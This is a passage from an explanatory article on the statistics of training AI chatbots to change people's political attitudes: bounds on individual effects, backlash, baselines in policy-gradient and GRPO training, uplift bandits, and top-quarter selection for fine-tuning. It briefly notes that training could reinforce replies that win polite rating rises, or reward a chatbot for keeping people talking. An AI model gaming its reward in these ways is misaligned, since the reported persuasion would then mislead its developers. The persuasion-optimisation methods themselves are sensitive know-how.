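| Individual effect | +25 | +15 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Y(1), matched in the opposite order | 75 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Individual effect | +55 | +30 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −25 |

Both matchings have an average effect of 10 points. Matching in the same order makes the individual effects as similar as possible, with a standard deviation of 7.6, while matching in the opposite order makes them as different as possible, with a standard deviation of 26.3. The true effects have a standard deviation of 12.6.

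A rougher calculation needs only the standard deviations of the two lists, s₁ with the conversation and s₀ without it. The variance of the individual effects is s₁² + s₀² − 2rs₁s₀, where r is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. Since r must lie between −1 and 1,

(s₁ − s₀)² ≤ variance of individual effects ≤ (s₁ + s₀)²

If both standard deviations are 25 points, as in many real surveys, the standard deviation of the individual effects could be anywhere from 0 to 50 points. Neyman advised assuming a perfect correlation, which here gives 0. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) uses the two extreme matchings instead, which can give tighter limits on the margin of error for the average effect.

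Comparing the spread of the two lists can also show who tended to gain. If ratings vary less with the treatment than without it, people who would have given high ratings without it must tend to have smaller or more negative effects. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) extends this result. The six people's ratings have a standard deviation of 16.3 without the conversation and 10.4 with it. Elif, who would have given the lowest rating without it, gained the most, and Chloe, who would have given the highest, lost 10 points.

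Recorded traits narrow the range by ruling out some matchings. If we know who is under 40, we can no longer match a young person's Y(0) with an older person's Y(1). We also know that the average effect is 5 points in the younger group and 15 in the older one, and this difference is part of the variation in effects. Sorting the ratings within each age group and adding the variance between the groups puts the standard deviation of the effects between 12.6 and 25.3 points, compared with 7.6 to 26.3 before. The new lower limit happens to equal the true value, but the upper limit falls by only 1 point.

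Traits help more when they predict people's answers well. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (Ji, Lei and Spector, 2026) examines whether the subscription offers in Virginia persuaded people to vote at all. Without traits, the persuasion rate among the 2,400 people in the data could be anywhere from 5.6 to 96.6 percent. With traits such as past turnout, the upper limit fell to 36.5 percent. A very high persuasion rate would require the offer to convert many people and drive away almost as many. The offer could not do both on that scale among habitual voters, few of whom would otherwise stay home, or among habitual non-voters, few of whom would otherwise vote. After allowing for sampling error, Ji and colleagues could say only that the rate was between 0 and about 41 percent.

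### When can one person's effect exclude zero?

A 95 percent prediction interval is a range that must contain the individual effect for at least 95 percent of people. For yes-or-no outcomes, it usually runs from −1 to +1. Zhang and Richardson also worked out when it can be narrower. For example, it narrows to +1 alone only if the average effect is at least 95 percentage points, which means almost everyone would say no without the conversation and yes with it.

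Ruling out negative effects on 5 percent or more of people is easier. It is enough that fewer than 5 percent of the control group say yes, or that fewer than 5 percent of the treated group say no. For example, if only 4 percent of people would sign a petition without the conversation, the conversation can dissuade at most 4 percent of people from signing.

For ratings, a similar argument gives the minimum share of people who gained. If 60 percent of the control group rate the policy below 50, but only 45 percent of the treated group rate it at 50 or below, the conversation must have moved at least 15 percent of people from below 50 to above it. The minimum share is the largest such gap at any point on the scale. A prediction interval can lie entirely above zero only if that gap reaches 95 percentage points.

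Suppose the ratings in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale. The average effect would then have to be about 98 points to guarantee that at least 95 percent of people gained. Real experiments find far smaller effects. An average effect of 10 points guarantees only that at least about 16 percent gained.

Finding these limits is a case of a problem posed by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) corrects a widely used version of the solution that can fail when outcomes take separate values, as whole-number ratings do. The matchings that give the largest and smallest variance do not always give the largest and smallest number of people driven away. Matching the six people's ratings in the opposite order lowers two ratings. But if the people who would have said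 50, 55 and 70 end at 45, 50 and 60, three ratings fall, and the average effect can still be 10.

A prediction interval for one person's effect can contain only zero even when the average effect is clearly not zero. Zhang and Richardson simulated a trial with 50,000 people in which a treatment helped 3 percent, hurt 1 percent and had no effect on the rest. The estimated average effect was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 2.2. Yet the 95 percent prediction interval for one person contained only zero, because the treatment did not affect 96 percent of people.

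Knowing more about a person can make the interval wider. In another of their invented examples, 95 percent of treated people and 5 percent of controls with a certain trait have a good outcome. At least 90 percent of this group must have benefited, so the 90 percent interval contains only +1. Among those who also have a second trait, the figures are 80 and 20 percent, and the interval runs from −1 to +1. Both intervals are correct for someone with both traits, because each covers 90 percent of a different group.

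Researchers can sometimes say how many people benefited without knowing which ones. Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, discuss an education experiment with 233 units. Using an earlier method, researchers could conclude with 90 percent confidence that at least 88 of them had positive effects. That method allowed for chance having put every unit with a large effect in the treated group. Chen and Li note that this is very unlikely under random assignment and that a realistic minimum is about half of the units.

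### Does persuasion drive anyone away?

Assuming no backlash narrows a wide range of possible persuasion rates to a single number, so it matters whether the assumption is true. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, looked for backlash where theory suggested they would find it. In one of three experiments, they showed 2,122 Americans evidence for gun control, evidence against it, or no evidence, shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. If people moved at all, they generally moved toward the evidence, including those who had started out on the other side. They found no backlash in the other two experiments either. A later note, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)*, lists eight corrections, none of which changes this conclusion.

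Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments and described the effects of political information as positive, small, homogeneous, and durable, the four words of the paper's title. Guess and Coppock also cite a project that repeated a famous study of backlash in 36 versions and found backlash in only one.

Other studies did find backlash. Guess and Coppock cite one in which correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated, and a second study found the same. Another found that some ways of presenting climate change pushed Republicans in the opposite direction from the one intended. Ji and colleagues allow for backlash in the newspaper experiment because earlier research had found that media exposure sometimes lowers turnout.

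Pressure may also provoke resistance. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), attempts to persuade increased people's sense of a threat to their freedom by about half a standard deviation in both the United States and the United Kingdom, and made them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. This is a reason to suspect backlash, but it doesn't show that backlash happened, because these are reactions to a campaign rather than changes of opinion on an issue.

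A negative average effect in some group would prove that backlash occurred, but positive averages cannot rule it out. Guess and Coppock consider differences in variance only partly informative, because many patterns of effects besides backlash can increase the spread of opinions.

The full distribution of answers sometimes reveals more than the average. In the table of six people, the average effect is positive in both age groups. But among the people under 40, one in three would rate the policy at 70 without the conversation, and none would rate it above 60 with the conversation. The conversation must therefore lower somebody's rating by at least 10 points, though an experimenter could not tell that it was Chloe's. This evidence disappears when the age groups are combined, because Farid rates the policy at 75 with the conversation.

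The assumption can also fail because a message persuades people. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalyzed a study of 56 television debates in seven countries that measured whether people's stated voting intention matched their eventual vote. They assumed that debates might clarify voters' preferences but would not confuse them, and found a persuasion rate of at most about 3 percent. They contrasted this with a study that compared people with and without access to a biased debate before Brazil's 1989 election. If that debate persuaded viewers to switch candidates, their votes would no longer match their earlier intentions, so successful persuasion would count as a negative effect.

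On balance, the evidence suggests that political messages rarely backfire on average in large groups. It doesn't support the stricter claim that nobody is driven away, which is almost certainly false for 0–100 ratings because careless answers alone would lower some people's ratings by a point or two. Most of the evidence comes from fixed texts, while a chatbot writes something new for each person and may sometimes annoy them. Assuming that backlash is limited is more defensible than assuming there is none. If the chatbot in the yes-or-no example drove away at most 5 percent of people, it converted between 10 and 15 percent, and its persuasion rate was between 16.7 and 25 percent.

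### Two systems with the same average

The uncertainty also affects comparisons between systems. Suppose System A converts 10 percent of people and drives nobody away, while System B converts 50 percent and drives away 40 percent. Both raise support from 40 to 50 percent, so a reward based only on final answers would on average be the same for both, even though System B changes the answers of nine people in ten and System A changes those of only one in ten.

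People's answers before the conversation can help distinguish these cases. In a hypothetical group, 40 of every 100 people say yes at the start, and most would give the same answer again without a persuasive conversation. The table shows how many say yes at the end.

| First answer | Control group | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (40 people) | 36 | 37 | 3 |
| No (60 people) | 4 | 13 | 47 |
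| Total (100 people) | 40 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 40 people who first said yes, only 3 say no after talking with System A, so it drove away at most 3 of them. Among those who first said no, only 4 would have said yes without the conversation, so it drove away at most 4 more. System A therefore drove away at most 7 people in 100. System B drove away at least 33, because 36 of the people who first said yes would have said yes again without the conversation, and only 3 say yes after talking with System B.

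## Does a learning algorithm need the individual effect?

Engineers can reward a single conversation even though nobody can observe one person's persuasion effect. Training only has to make the better replies more likely, and for that the scores need to be right on average, not for each person. Ana's conversation can therefore have a score of its own, and engineers aren't limited to scoring a whole version of the chatbot against a control group.

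Reinforcement learning usually works without the outcomes of the actions not taken. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a system repeatedly picks one of several actions and receives only that action's reward. A gambler never finds out what another machine would have paid on the same turn, but can still learn which machine pays best.

### How Y(0) drops out

Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot sends one reply per conversation. Let Y(a) be the rating a person would give after reply a, and Y(0) the rating without any conversation. The engineer wants to maximize the average effect:

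J = average of [Y(a) − Y(0)]

Let x be the information available to the chatbot before it replies, such as the person's message and perhaps their starting attitude. The policy picks reply a with probability π(a | x). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction of adjustment that increases J fastest.

Among people with the same x, the average effect is

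Σ π(a | x) × E[Y(a) − Y(0) | x]

where Σ adds up all possible replies and E[… | x] is the mean among those people. This holds because, once x is given, chance alone picks the reply. People who get one reply therefore have the same Y(0) on average as people who get another.

Training changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is

Σ ∇π(a | x) × E[Y(a) | x] − E[Y(0) | x] × Σ ∇π(a | x)

The probabilities always add up to 1. If some rise, others must fall by the same total, so the last sum is zero and the whole Y(0) term disappears. Since ∇π equals π × ∇log π, the remaining term can be written as an average over the replies the chatbot actually sends:

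∇J = average of [Y(a) × ∇log π(a | x)]

Everything in this formula is observable. Each conversation contributes its final rating multiplied by the direction that makes its reply more likely. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gives the same formula for training language models on any reward. If a conversation has several replies, the argument applies to each one, because no reply can change what the person would have thought without the conversation.

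An example with two possible replies shows the cancellation. Suppose the chatbot tells a story 80 percent of the time and quotes a statistic 20 percent of the time. For the parameter that makes the story more likely, ∇log π is 0.2 after a story and −0.8 after a statistic. Ana's Y(0) of 50 contributes 50 × 0.2 = 10 to the gradient estimate after a story and 50 × (−0.8) = −40 after a statistic. Its average contribution is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0.

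The final rating is therefore a noisy but unbiased reward for learning which replies to reinforce, though it is not an unbiased measure of how far anyone moved. Final ratings still put the conversations of Chloe, Ana and Elif in the wrong order. These errors average out over many conversations because each reply goes to a similar mix of people like Chloe, who would have given a high rating after almost any reply, and people like Elif.

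Research on marketing and health apps reached the same conclusion. In marketing, an action's uplift is the difference it makes compared with no action. *Reinforcement Learning for Uplift Modeling* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2019) shows that the policy with the highest average uplift also has the highest average response. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) notes that the best action does not depend on what the reward would have been without any action.

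If one reply makes people raise their ratings out of politeness, training will reinforce that reply, and knowing Y(0) would not prevent it.

### What knowing Y(0) would add

Knowing Y(0) could make learning faster by reducing noise. Suppose half the people are opponents with a Y(0) of 30 and half are supporters with a Y(0) of 70. A story raises everyone's rating by 10 points and a statistic raises it by 4. The chatbot sends each reply half the time. The table shows each conversation's score after subtracting different baselines.

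| Baseline | Story, opponent | Story, supporter | Statistic, opponent | Statistic, supporter | Noise in the push toward the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +40 | +80 | +34 | +74 | 30.2 |
| Average of all final ratings (57) | −17 | +23 | −23 | +17 | 10.0 |
| The person's Y(0) (30 or 70) | +10 | +10 | +4 | +4 | 3.5 |
| Final rating predicted from starting attitude (37 or 77) | +3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

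A conversation's push toward the story is half its score if the chatbot told the story, and minus half its score if it quoted the statistic. The average push is 1.5 in every row, and only the noise, measured as the standard deviation of the push, changes.

In this example, predicting the final rating from the starting attitude works better than knowing everyone's exact Y(0). The prediction also includes the 7 points that the two replies add on average, leaving only the difference between them. It removes all the noise here because each person's starting attitude identifies their group exactly. Real predictions are less accurate. With the reliability of 0.8 assumed earlier, a baseline computed from the first rating would reduce the standard deviation of the scores from 25 points to 15.

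Subtracting Y(0) can even increase the noise. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split a reward into a part that the system's actions can affect and a part that they cannot. Removing the second part leaves the best policy unchanged, but it reduces the noise only if that part's variance is greater than −2 times its covariance with the first.

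The six people in the invented table fail this test. Their individual effects have a standard deviation of 12.6, compared with 10.4 for their final ratings after the conversation, because people with a low Y(0) tended to gain the most. A reward equal to each person's true effect would therefore be noisier than the final rating. Using Y(0) as a predictor would be better, since subtracting 41 percent of each person's Y(0) from their final rating would reduce the standard deviation to 8.0.

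A baseline may also use information that the chatbot never receives, as long as the reply cannot affect it. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proves this with the same argument about probabilities that add up to 1. In one example, a system sends each computing job to one of two servers, and a good choice can look bad if a burst of large jobs arrives next. A baseline that accounted for the later arrivals reduced the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50.

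In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to information that emerges only after the action. In their example, Alice plays soccer badly but wins because her new teammate turns out to be excellent. If the baseline includes the teammate's skill, it already predicts the win, so Alice's mistakes earn almost no credit. They prove that such a baseline adds no bias and never increases the variance of the scores if the information is independent of the action. A persuasion system's baseline could include news that breaks during the conversation, and it could also include Y(0) if Y(0) were observable.

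A person's own guess at Y(0) does not qualify, because the reply may influence the guess. Suppose people who hear the story move by 10 points but overestimate their Y(0) by 8, while people who hear the statistic move by 4 and guess correctly. Subtracting the guesses gives the story a score of 2 and the statistic a score of 4, so training would favor the statistic even though it persuades less.

### A person cannot be rewound

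Mao and colleagues learn their baselines efficiently by replaying the same sequence of jobs while the system makes different choices. Many methods for training language models use repetition in a similar way. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates a group of attempts at the same prompt, typically 8 or 16, and compares each with the others:

score of an attempt = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

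*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of four attempts at a math question, two right and two wrong. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1.

According to *Li²SAO* (2026), the method works well when several comparable attempts are easy to collect. *FetchMan* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot in simulation, starts each group of eight attempts from the same state. That is easy in simulation but infeasible in the real world, including with people. The chatbot can write eight replies to Ana's message, but it can send only one, and she will give only one final rating.

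The comparison therefore has to be between different people, and the differences between them affect the reward. The table applies GRPO's formula to the opponents and supporters from the last example. One column puts all four conversations in a single group. The other is for the hypothetical case where we could rewind each person so that they hear the story twice and the statistic twice.

| Conversation | Final rating | Score among different people | Score with rewinding |
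|---|---|---|---|
| Story, opponent | 40 | −0.84 | +1 |
| Story, supporter | 80 | +1.14 | +1 |
| Statistic, opponent | 34 | −1.14 | −1 |
| Statistic, supporter | 74 | +0.84 | −1 |

This group is balanced, because each reply went to one opponent and one supporter. Random assignment could also send both stories to opponents and both statistics to supporters, which would put the stories 34 points behind. The opposite assignment would put them 46 points ahead. There are six ways to assign two stories and two statistics to these four people, and the stories lead by 6 points in the other four. The average over all six is also 6, which is the true difference between the replies, so comparing different people adds a lot of noise but no bias.

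GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns both the 34-point deficit and the 46-point lead into a gap of 2, so the scores no longer exactly follow the average effect. The division also gives extra weight to groups whose ratings happen to be close together. Xu and Ding avoid this by scaling scores across a whole batch of prompts instead of within each small group.

Their method also needs only one attempt per prompt at a time, because it takes its baseline from a running record of earlier attempts at that prompt. On five sets of math problems, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points. But the record is only useful if the same prompt keeps coming back. Ana may never return, and if she does, the earlier conversation may have changed her. Her baseline must instead come from people like her, by predicting her final rating from her recorded traits.

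An algorithm can also compare situations that are similar but not identical. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains assistants to help simulated users with tasks, groups turns by a short description of what the user needs, what information is missing and what the assistant has already tried. A persuasion system could likewise compare replies to people who raised the same objection. Broader descriptions allow more comparisons, but the people in each group differ more.

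Even identical starting points would not fully solve the problem of assigning credit to individual replies. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's group mean estimates only the reward expected at the start of an episode, and finds that this causes a growing bias in credit estimates when rewards arrive at every turn. With a single rating at the end, the average update stays correct, but the group mean still does not account for how the conversation has gone so far, which leaves more noise in the scores of later replies.

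Real systems learn from people without seeing how the same person would have responded to something else. The short-video app Kuaishou trains its recommender on how long users watch each video, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). The system compares each watch time with the same user's record for videos of similar length. The top quarter of results in a batch score +1, videos that users explicitly dislike score −1, and the rest score 0. In a randomized online test, users spent 0.23 percent longer in the app than users of the previous version, and posted 6.4 percent more comments.

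The user's history is the baseline here, and it is fixed before the next video starts. Persuasion is harder because Ana supplied only one earlier rating, while a regular viewer supplies a long record of watching times. Sorting results into three scores also changes the goal, since the system no longer maximizes average watching time. Rewarding only the largest rises in people's ratings would change a persuasion system's goal in the same way.

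### Choosing whom to contact

So far, the chatbot has talked with everyone and chosen only what to write. A campaign with a limited budget also has to choose whom to talk to, and then Y(0) matters. In the invented table of six people, the average rating after the conversation is 55 in both age groups, so final ratings give no reason to prefer either group. Without the conversation, the average would be 50 for the younger people and 40 for the older people, so the conversation raises the younger group's average by 5 points and the older group's by 15.

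If the campaign can hold only three conversations and picks the people with the highest final ratings, it will contact Farid, Chloe and Ana. Their effects add up to 15 points. Contacting the three older people would gain 45 points. The best choice, Elif, Ben and Farid, would gain 65, but the campaign could not identify them from age alone.

The earlier derivation fails because the system receives no rating from people it skips. If contacting someone brings a reward of Y(1) and skipping them brings zero, the difference in reward between the two choices is Y(1) instead of Y(1) − Y(0). This reward always favors contact and, when places are limited, favors people who already agree.

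Adding "no contact" as an action fixes this. The system must sometimes choose it at random and still ask the person for a rating, which becomes the reward for that action. Among people with the same recorded traits, the average reward for contact minus the average reward for no contact is then the conditional average effect. If each conversation uses limited resources, the system should contact only people for whom the expected effect is large enough to justify it.

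Greenewald and colleagues developed a version of this for HeartSteps, a phone app that can suggest a walk up to five times a day. At each opportunity, their algorithm chooses a suggestion and then randomly decides whether to send it. If p is the probability of sending it, the estimated effect is

outcome / p, if the app sends the suggestion

−outcome / (1 − p), if it does not

Suppose a campaign contacts Ana with probability one half. If it contacts her, her rating of 55, divided by that probability, gives an estimate of +110. If it doesn't, her rating of 50 gives −100. The two estimates average 5, her exact individual effect. So an unbiased estimate of one person's effect exists, but any single estimate is useless as a description of her. Subtracting 42, the rating predicted from her first answer, changes the estimates to +26 and −16, which still average 5. A learning algorithm can average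 such estimates over thousands of people.

The method also works when people's behavior without contact changes over time. The effect of a suggestion to walk may be fairly stable even if people's walking varies with the weather and the day of the week. *RoME* (2023), a later algorithm for health apps, also relies on the estimate staying unbiased however the outcome without contact changes. In politics, that outcome could change with the week's news. But a phone can count the steps of someone who gets no suggestion, whereas a campaign has to get people it didn't contact to answer a survey.

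Li and colleagues use the idea to train a marketing system on records of past campaigns. In their example, a restaurant hands out coupons. Some customers would have come anyway, and others may stay away because the coupon annoyed them. If a customer in the records received the action the policy would choose, the customer's response counts in the policy's favor. If the policy would choose an action but the customer received none, the response counts against it. The system gives a response more weight the rarer that customer's treatment was in the records.

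In data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, their system's choice of recipients gained an estimated 4.6 extra website visits per 100 customers, compared with 3.6 for the best alternative. On a more traditional measure of uplift, the two were almost tied, at 0.0656 and 0.0650, so the advantage depends on the measure.

*Uplifting Bandits* (Hsieh, Kasiviswanathan and Kveton, 2022) studies campaigns that each affect only a few customers. Two campaigns differ in total reward by the same amount as they differ in uplift, so the best campaign is the same by either measure. But the system can learn uplift much faster, because it can ignore random variation among customers a campaign doesn't affect. If there are 1,000 customers and each campaign affects 10, the upper limit on the reward lost during learning falls by a factor of about 10,000. The system doesn't need to know in advance what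 customers would do without a campaign, because it can learn this along the way.

A mistaken estimate of that behavior can nevertheless cause lasting errors. The algorithm scores each campaign by subtracting the expected purchases of only the customers that campaign affects, so an error about one customer raises or lowers the scores of some campaigns but not others. The error would cancel if the algorithm subtracted the same amount from every campaign's score.

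### Counting converts and penalizing backlash

Some goals depend on more than the average effect, even when the chatbot talks with everyone. In the earlier example, System A converts 10 percent of people and drives nobody away, while System B converts 50 percent and drives away 40 percent. If each convert adds 1 point and each person driven away subtracts 1, both systems score 10 points per 100 people. If each person driven away subtracts 2 points instead, System A still scores 10, but System B scores −30.

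Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, study this problem in medicine, where doctors may consider it worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one. They show that the value of treating a group is

benefit × average effect + (benefit − harm) × share harmed − cost

where "benefit" and "harm" are the weights given to helping and harming one person. With equal weights, the share harmed drops out, and the average effect is enough. With unequal weights, the result depends on a share that no experiment can pin down without further assumptions.

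One response is to prepare for the worst case, but this requires choosing a baseline. If backlash counts twice as much as persuasion, a chatbot that raises support from 40 to 50 percent could be worth anything from +10 to −30 points per 100 people. Someone who wants to be sure of doing no worse than silence would leave it off, while someone whose baseline is always using it would leave it on. When Ben-Michael and colleagues learned rules for using an invasive heart test, the recommended rules also varied substantially with the weights and the baseline.

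Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out exactly which goals allow policies to be compared using data in which chance decided the treatment among people with the same recorded traits. The goal must be additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one of a person's potential outcomes, plus, if necessary, a term that does not depend on the decision. The table applies this rule to some possible goals for a persuasion system.

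| Goal | Can experiments rank policies by it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average effect | Yes | Y(0) is the same whatever the chatbot writes |
| Come as close as possible to each person's best achievable rating | Yes | The best achievable rating does not depend on the reply chosen |
| Convert as many people as possible | No | A conversion requires a no without the conversation and a yes with it |
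| Maximize the share who gain at least 5 points | No | The gain of each person involves both outcomes |
| Avoid long conversations with people whom a short message would convince | Yes | The penalty involves only the answer after a short message |

A goal can therefore mention counterfactuals and still be learnable. Nobody can observe Ana's best achievable rating, but like Y(0), it is a constant that drops out when the engineer compares policies. If the goal is to avoid needlessly long conversations, the engineer can send short messages to a random group and estimate how many people of each kind the messages convince. The final rating after a long conversation would not contain that information, so training would also need the results from the short-message group.

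If we assumed there was no backlash, conversions would be learnable. Koch and Imai prove that an assumption of this kind makes every goal additive when answers are yes or no. But it can't help an engineer who wants to penalize backlash, because it rules backlash out.

A practical substitute is to penalize the chatbot when someone who said yes before the conversation says no afterward. Both answers are observable, so the reward is well defined for every conversation. Some of these people would have switched anyway, so the penalty doesn't exactly track backlash, but it would clearly distinguish System A from System B.

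### People who leave before the end

Y(0) also affects the comparison between replies when the chatbot's replies influence who gives a final rating. Suppose 50 opponents with a Y(0) of 30 and 50 supporters with a Y(0) of 70 start a conversation. A gentle reply keeps everyone talking and raises each rating by 5 points, so the final ratings average 55. A pushy reply changes nobody's mind but makes 40 of the opponents quit before giving a final rating. The remaining 60 ratings average 63.3, so the pushy reply appears to be 8.3 points better than the gentle one.

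In the derivation, Y(0) dropped out because people who got different replies had the same Y(0) on average. This is still true among everyone who started the conversation, but not among those who finished it. Comparing people with the same starting attitude solves the problem in this example, because opponents end at 30 after the pushy reply and 35 after the gentle one. But this fails if the people who quit differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as a strong dislike of being lectured.

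Giving everyone who quits a score of zero would fill in the missing rewards, but the chatbot could then earn points by keeping people in the conversation, whether or not it persuaded them. It is safer to ask everyone who started for a final rating, including those who left, although some will refuse.

### Better than other replies, or better than nothing

Training without a control group can find the best available reply even if that reply is worse than no conversation. Suppose ratings would average 57 without a conversation, 55 after a story and 52 after a statistic. An algorithm that receives only final ratings will correctly favor the story. The average reward will rise during training as stories become more common, although each story lowers ratings by 2 points on average. Favorable news could also raise the reward without any improvement in the replies. To claim that the chatbot persuades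 people, its developers need a control group, or a "no contact" action that serves the same purpose.

Li and colleagues argue that systems should learn from uplift directly, because imperfect policies look worse when measured by uplift than by raw response. Suppose people's average rating would be 50 without a conversation and 60 with the best possible policy, and the learned policy reaches 58. It achieves 97 percent of the best possible rating but 80 percent of the best possible uplift. The comparison is useful for judging the system but doesn't prove that training on uplift produces a better policy, because both percentages describe the same 2-point shortfall.

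In simulated data, their system beat methods that learned from raw responses. It reached an uplift of 0.140 out of a possible 0.147, compared with 0.127 for the best competitor. But the systems also used different kinds of models, so the choice of reward may not explain the gap. Learning from uplift could plausibly help because people's starting attitudes usually vary far more than the effects of the replies do, so a model trained to predict final ratings may mostly learn who already agreed.

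## How much does one conversation's score tell the learner?

Over enough conversations, final ratings steer a learning algorithm in the right direction. A single rating reveals very little about the conversation behind it, because most of the variation in ratings comes from elsewhere. A final rating can be split into three parts:

final rating = average for people with that starting attitude + the conversation's own contribution + everything else

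The conversation's own contribution is how much further the chatbot's side of it would move people, on average, than a typical persuasive conversation would. "Everything else" covers drift, careless answers and politeness, as well as real persuasion that depends on the person. If Ana is easier to persuade than most people, her rating will rise more than usual even after mediocre replies. The extra rise is a real effect on her, but it is no reason to prefer the replies she got.

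If the three parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the final ratings. The average effect of talking with the chatbot does not affect that variance, because it raises every rating by the same amount.

### Three experiments on 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides real figures for these parts. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The first compared models of different sizes, the second tested extra training for persuasion, and the third tested some of the most capable models of the time. The participants were UK adults, and each attitude score averaged three answers on 0–100 scales. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average persuasive conversation raised attitude scores by 9.4 points compared with control groups, who chatted about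 neutral subjects such as cats or dogs.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, but their abstract gives the number of responses as the number of participants. This probably matters little for comparing groups, since people were randomly assigned a treatment each time. But the experiments sampled only a little over half as many different people as the abstract's count.

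Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of people dropped out after being assigned to a condition and gave no final rating, and the rates differed somewhat between conditions. When the researchers assumed that these people had kept their starting attitudes, the main findings stayed essentially the same.

### Where the variation comes from

The standard errors from the second experiment allow a rough reconstruction of the three parts. One comparison covers 19,337 conversations, about half of them with a particular kind of training, and has a standard error of 0.22 points. For two groups of equal size,

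standard error = 2 × standard deviation / √(number of conversations)

so the standard deviation is about 0.22 × 139 / 2, or 15 points. This is the spread of final attitudes among people who started in the same place. Each extra point at the start went with 0.79 extra points at the end, and the precision of that estimate implies that starting attitudes had a standard deviation of about 20 points.

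The table adds one assumption, that conversations truly differ from each other with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Part of the final attitude | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attitude | 16 | 257 | 52% |
| Conversation's own contribution (assumed) | 3 | 9 | 2% |
| Everything else | 15 | 224 | 46% |
| Total | 22 | 490 | 100% |

Engineers can remove most of the first part with a baseline that uses the starting attitude. The conversation's effect then makes up about 4 percent of the score's remaining variance.

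The 3-point figure is a guess. The average effects of the eight rhetorical strategies that the models used had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The standard deviation across individual conversations is presumably higher, since conversations that follow the same strategy also differ. Nobody can measure it directly, because each conversation happened once, with one person. To tell a good conversation from a receptive listener, researchers would have to repeat the same conversation with many people, but different people would write different replies and so change the conversation.

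### Picking the top quarter

Suppose that an engineer keeps the quarter of conversations with the highest scores and trains a model to imitate them. Conversations truly differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the other noise has a standard deviation of 18. That is a little more than in the experiments, as might happen if people answered one question instead of three. The scores then have a standard deviation of

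√(3² + 18²) = 18.2

On a bell curve, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations look 23 points better than average. But only 9/333 of the variance in scores, or 2.7 percent, comes from the conversations themselves. The chosen conversations are therefore expected to be truly better by only 2.7 percent of 23 points, or about 0.6 points. The other 22 or so points come from receptive people, unusually low first answers and other luck. About 42 percent of the chosen conversations are worse than average.

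If the engineer could somehow see the true quality of each conversation, the top quarter would be 3.8 points better than average.

The earlier result that noise cancels out applies to averages over all conversations. Selecting the highest scores keeps the lucky conversations and drops the unlucky ones that would offset them, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Collecting more conversations doesn't help. Even with a million, the top quarter would still look 23 points better than average but actually be 0.6 points better.

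We can also learn almost nothing about the real advantage from the apparent one. In the next table, the other noise stays at 18 points and only the size of the true differences between conversations changes.

| True standard deviation between conversations | How much better the top quarter looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |

An engineer who saw an advantage of 23 or 24 points could not tell which row applied. The true advantage grows roughly with the square of the differences between conversations, so the accuracy of the 3-point guess matters a lot.

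Comparing two conversations is no easier. If one is truly 3 points better than another, it gets the higher score only about 55 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can still make progress by taking many small steps and collecting new conversations after each one, but it needs many conversations.

### Imitating the most successful conversations

The second experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* made this kind of selection in practice. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example texts, with about 9,300 conversations from the first experiment as the examples.

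To choose the examples, they first dropped all conversations with six models whose average effect was smaller than that of a fixed message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining person's final attitude from the issue, the starting attitude, demographic details and a few other answers, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction.

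Ana's conversation would probably not have been selected. In the second experiment, people who started at 40 and talked with a model without persuasion training ended at about 51 on average. Her 55 is 4 points above that prediction, and the top quarter would begin roughly 10 points above it. Conversations with firm supporters would rarely be selected. Someone who starts at 95 is predicted to end at about 95, so even a rise to 100 is only 5 points above the prediction. The selection therefore favors people whose scores have room to rise, whatever the chatbot wrote to them.

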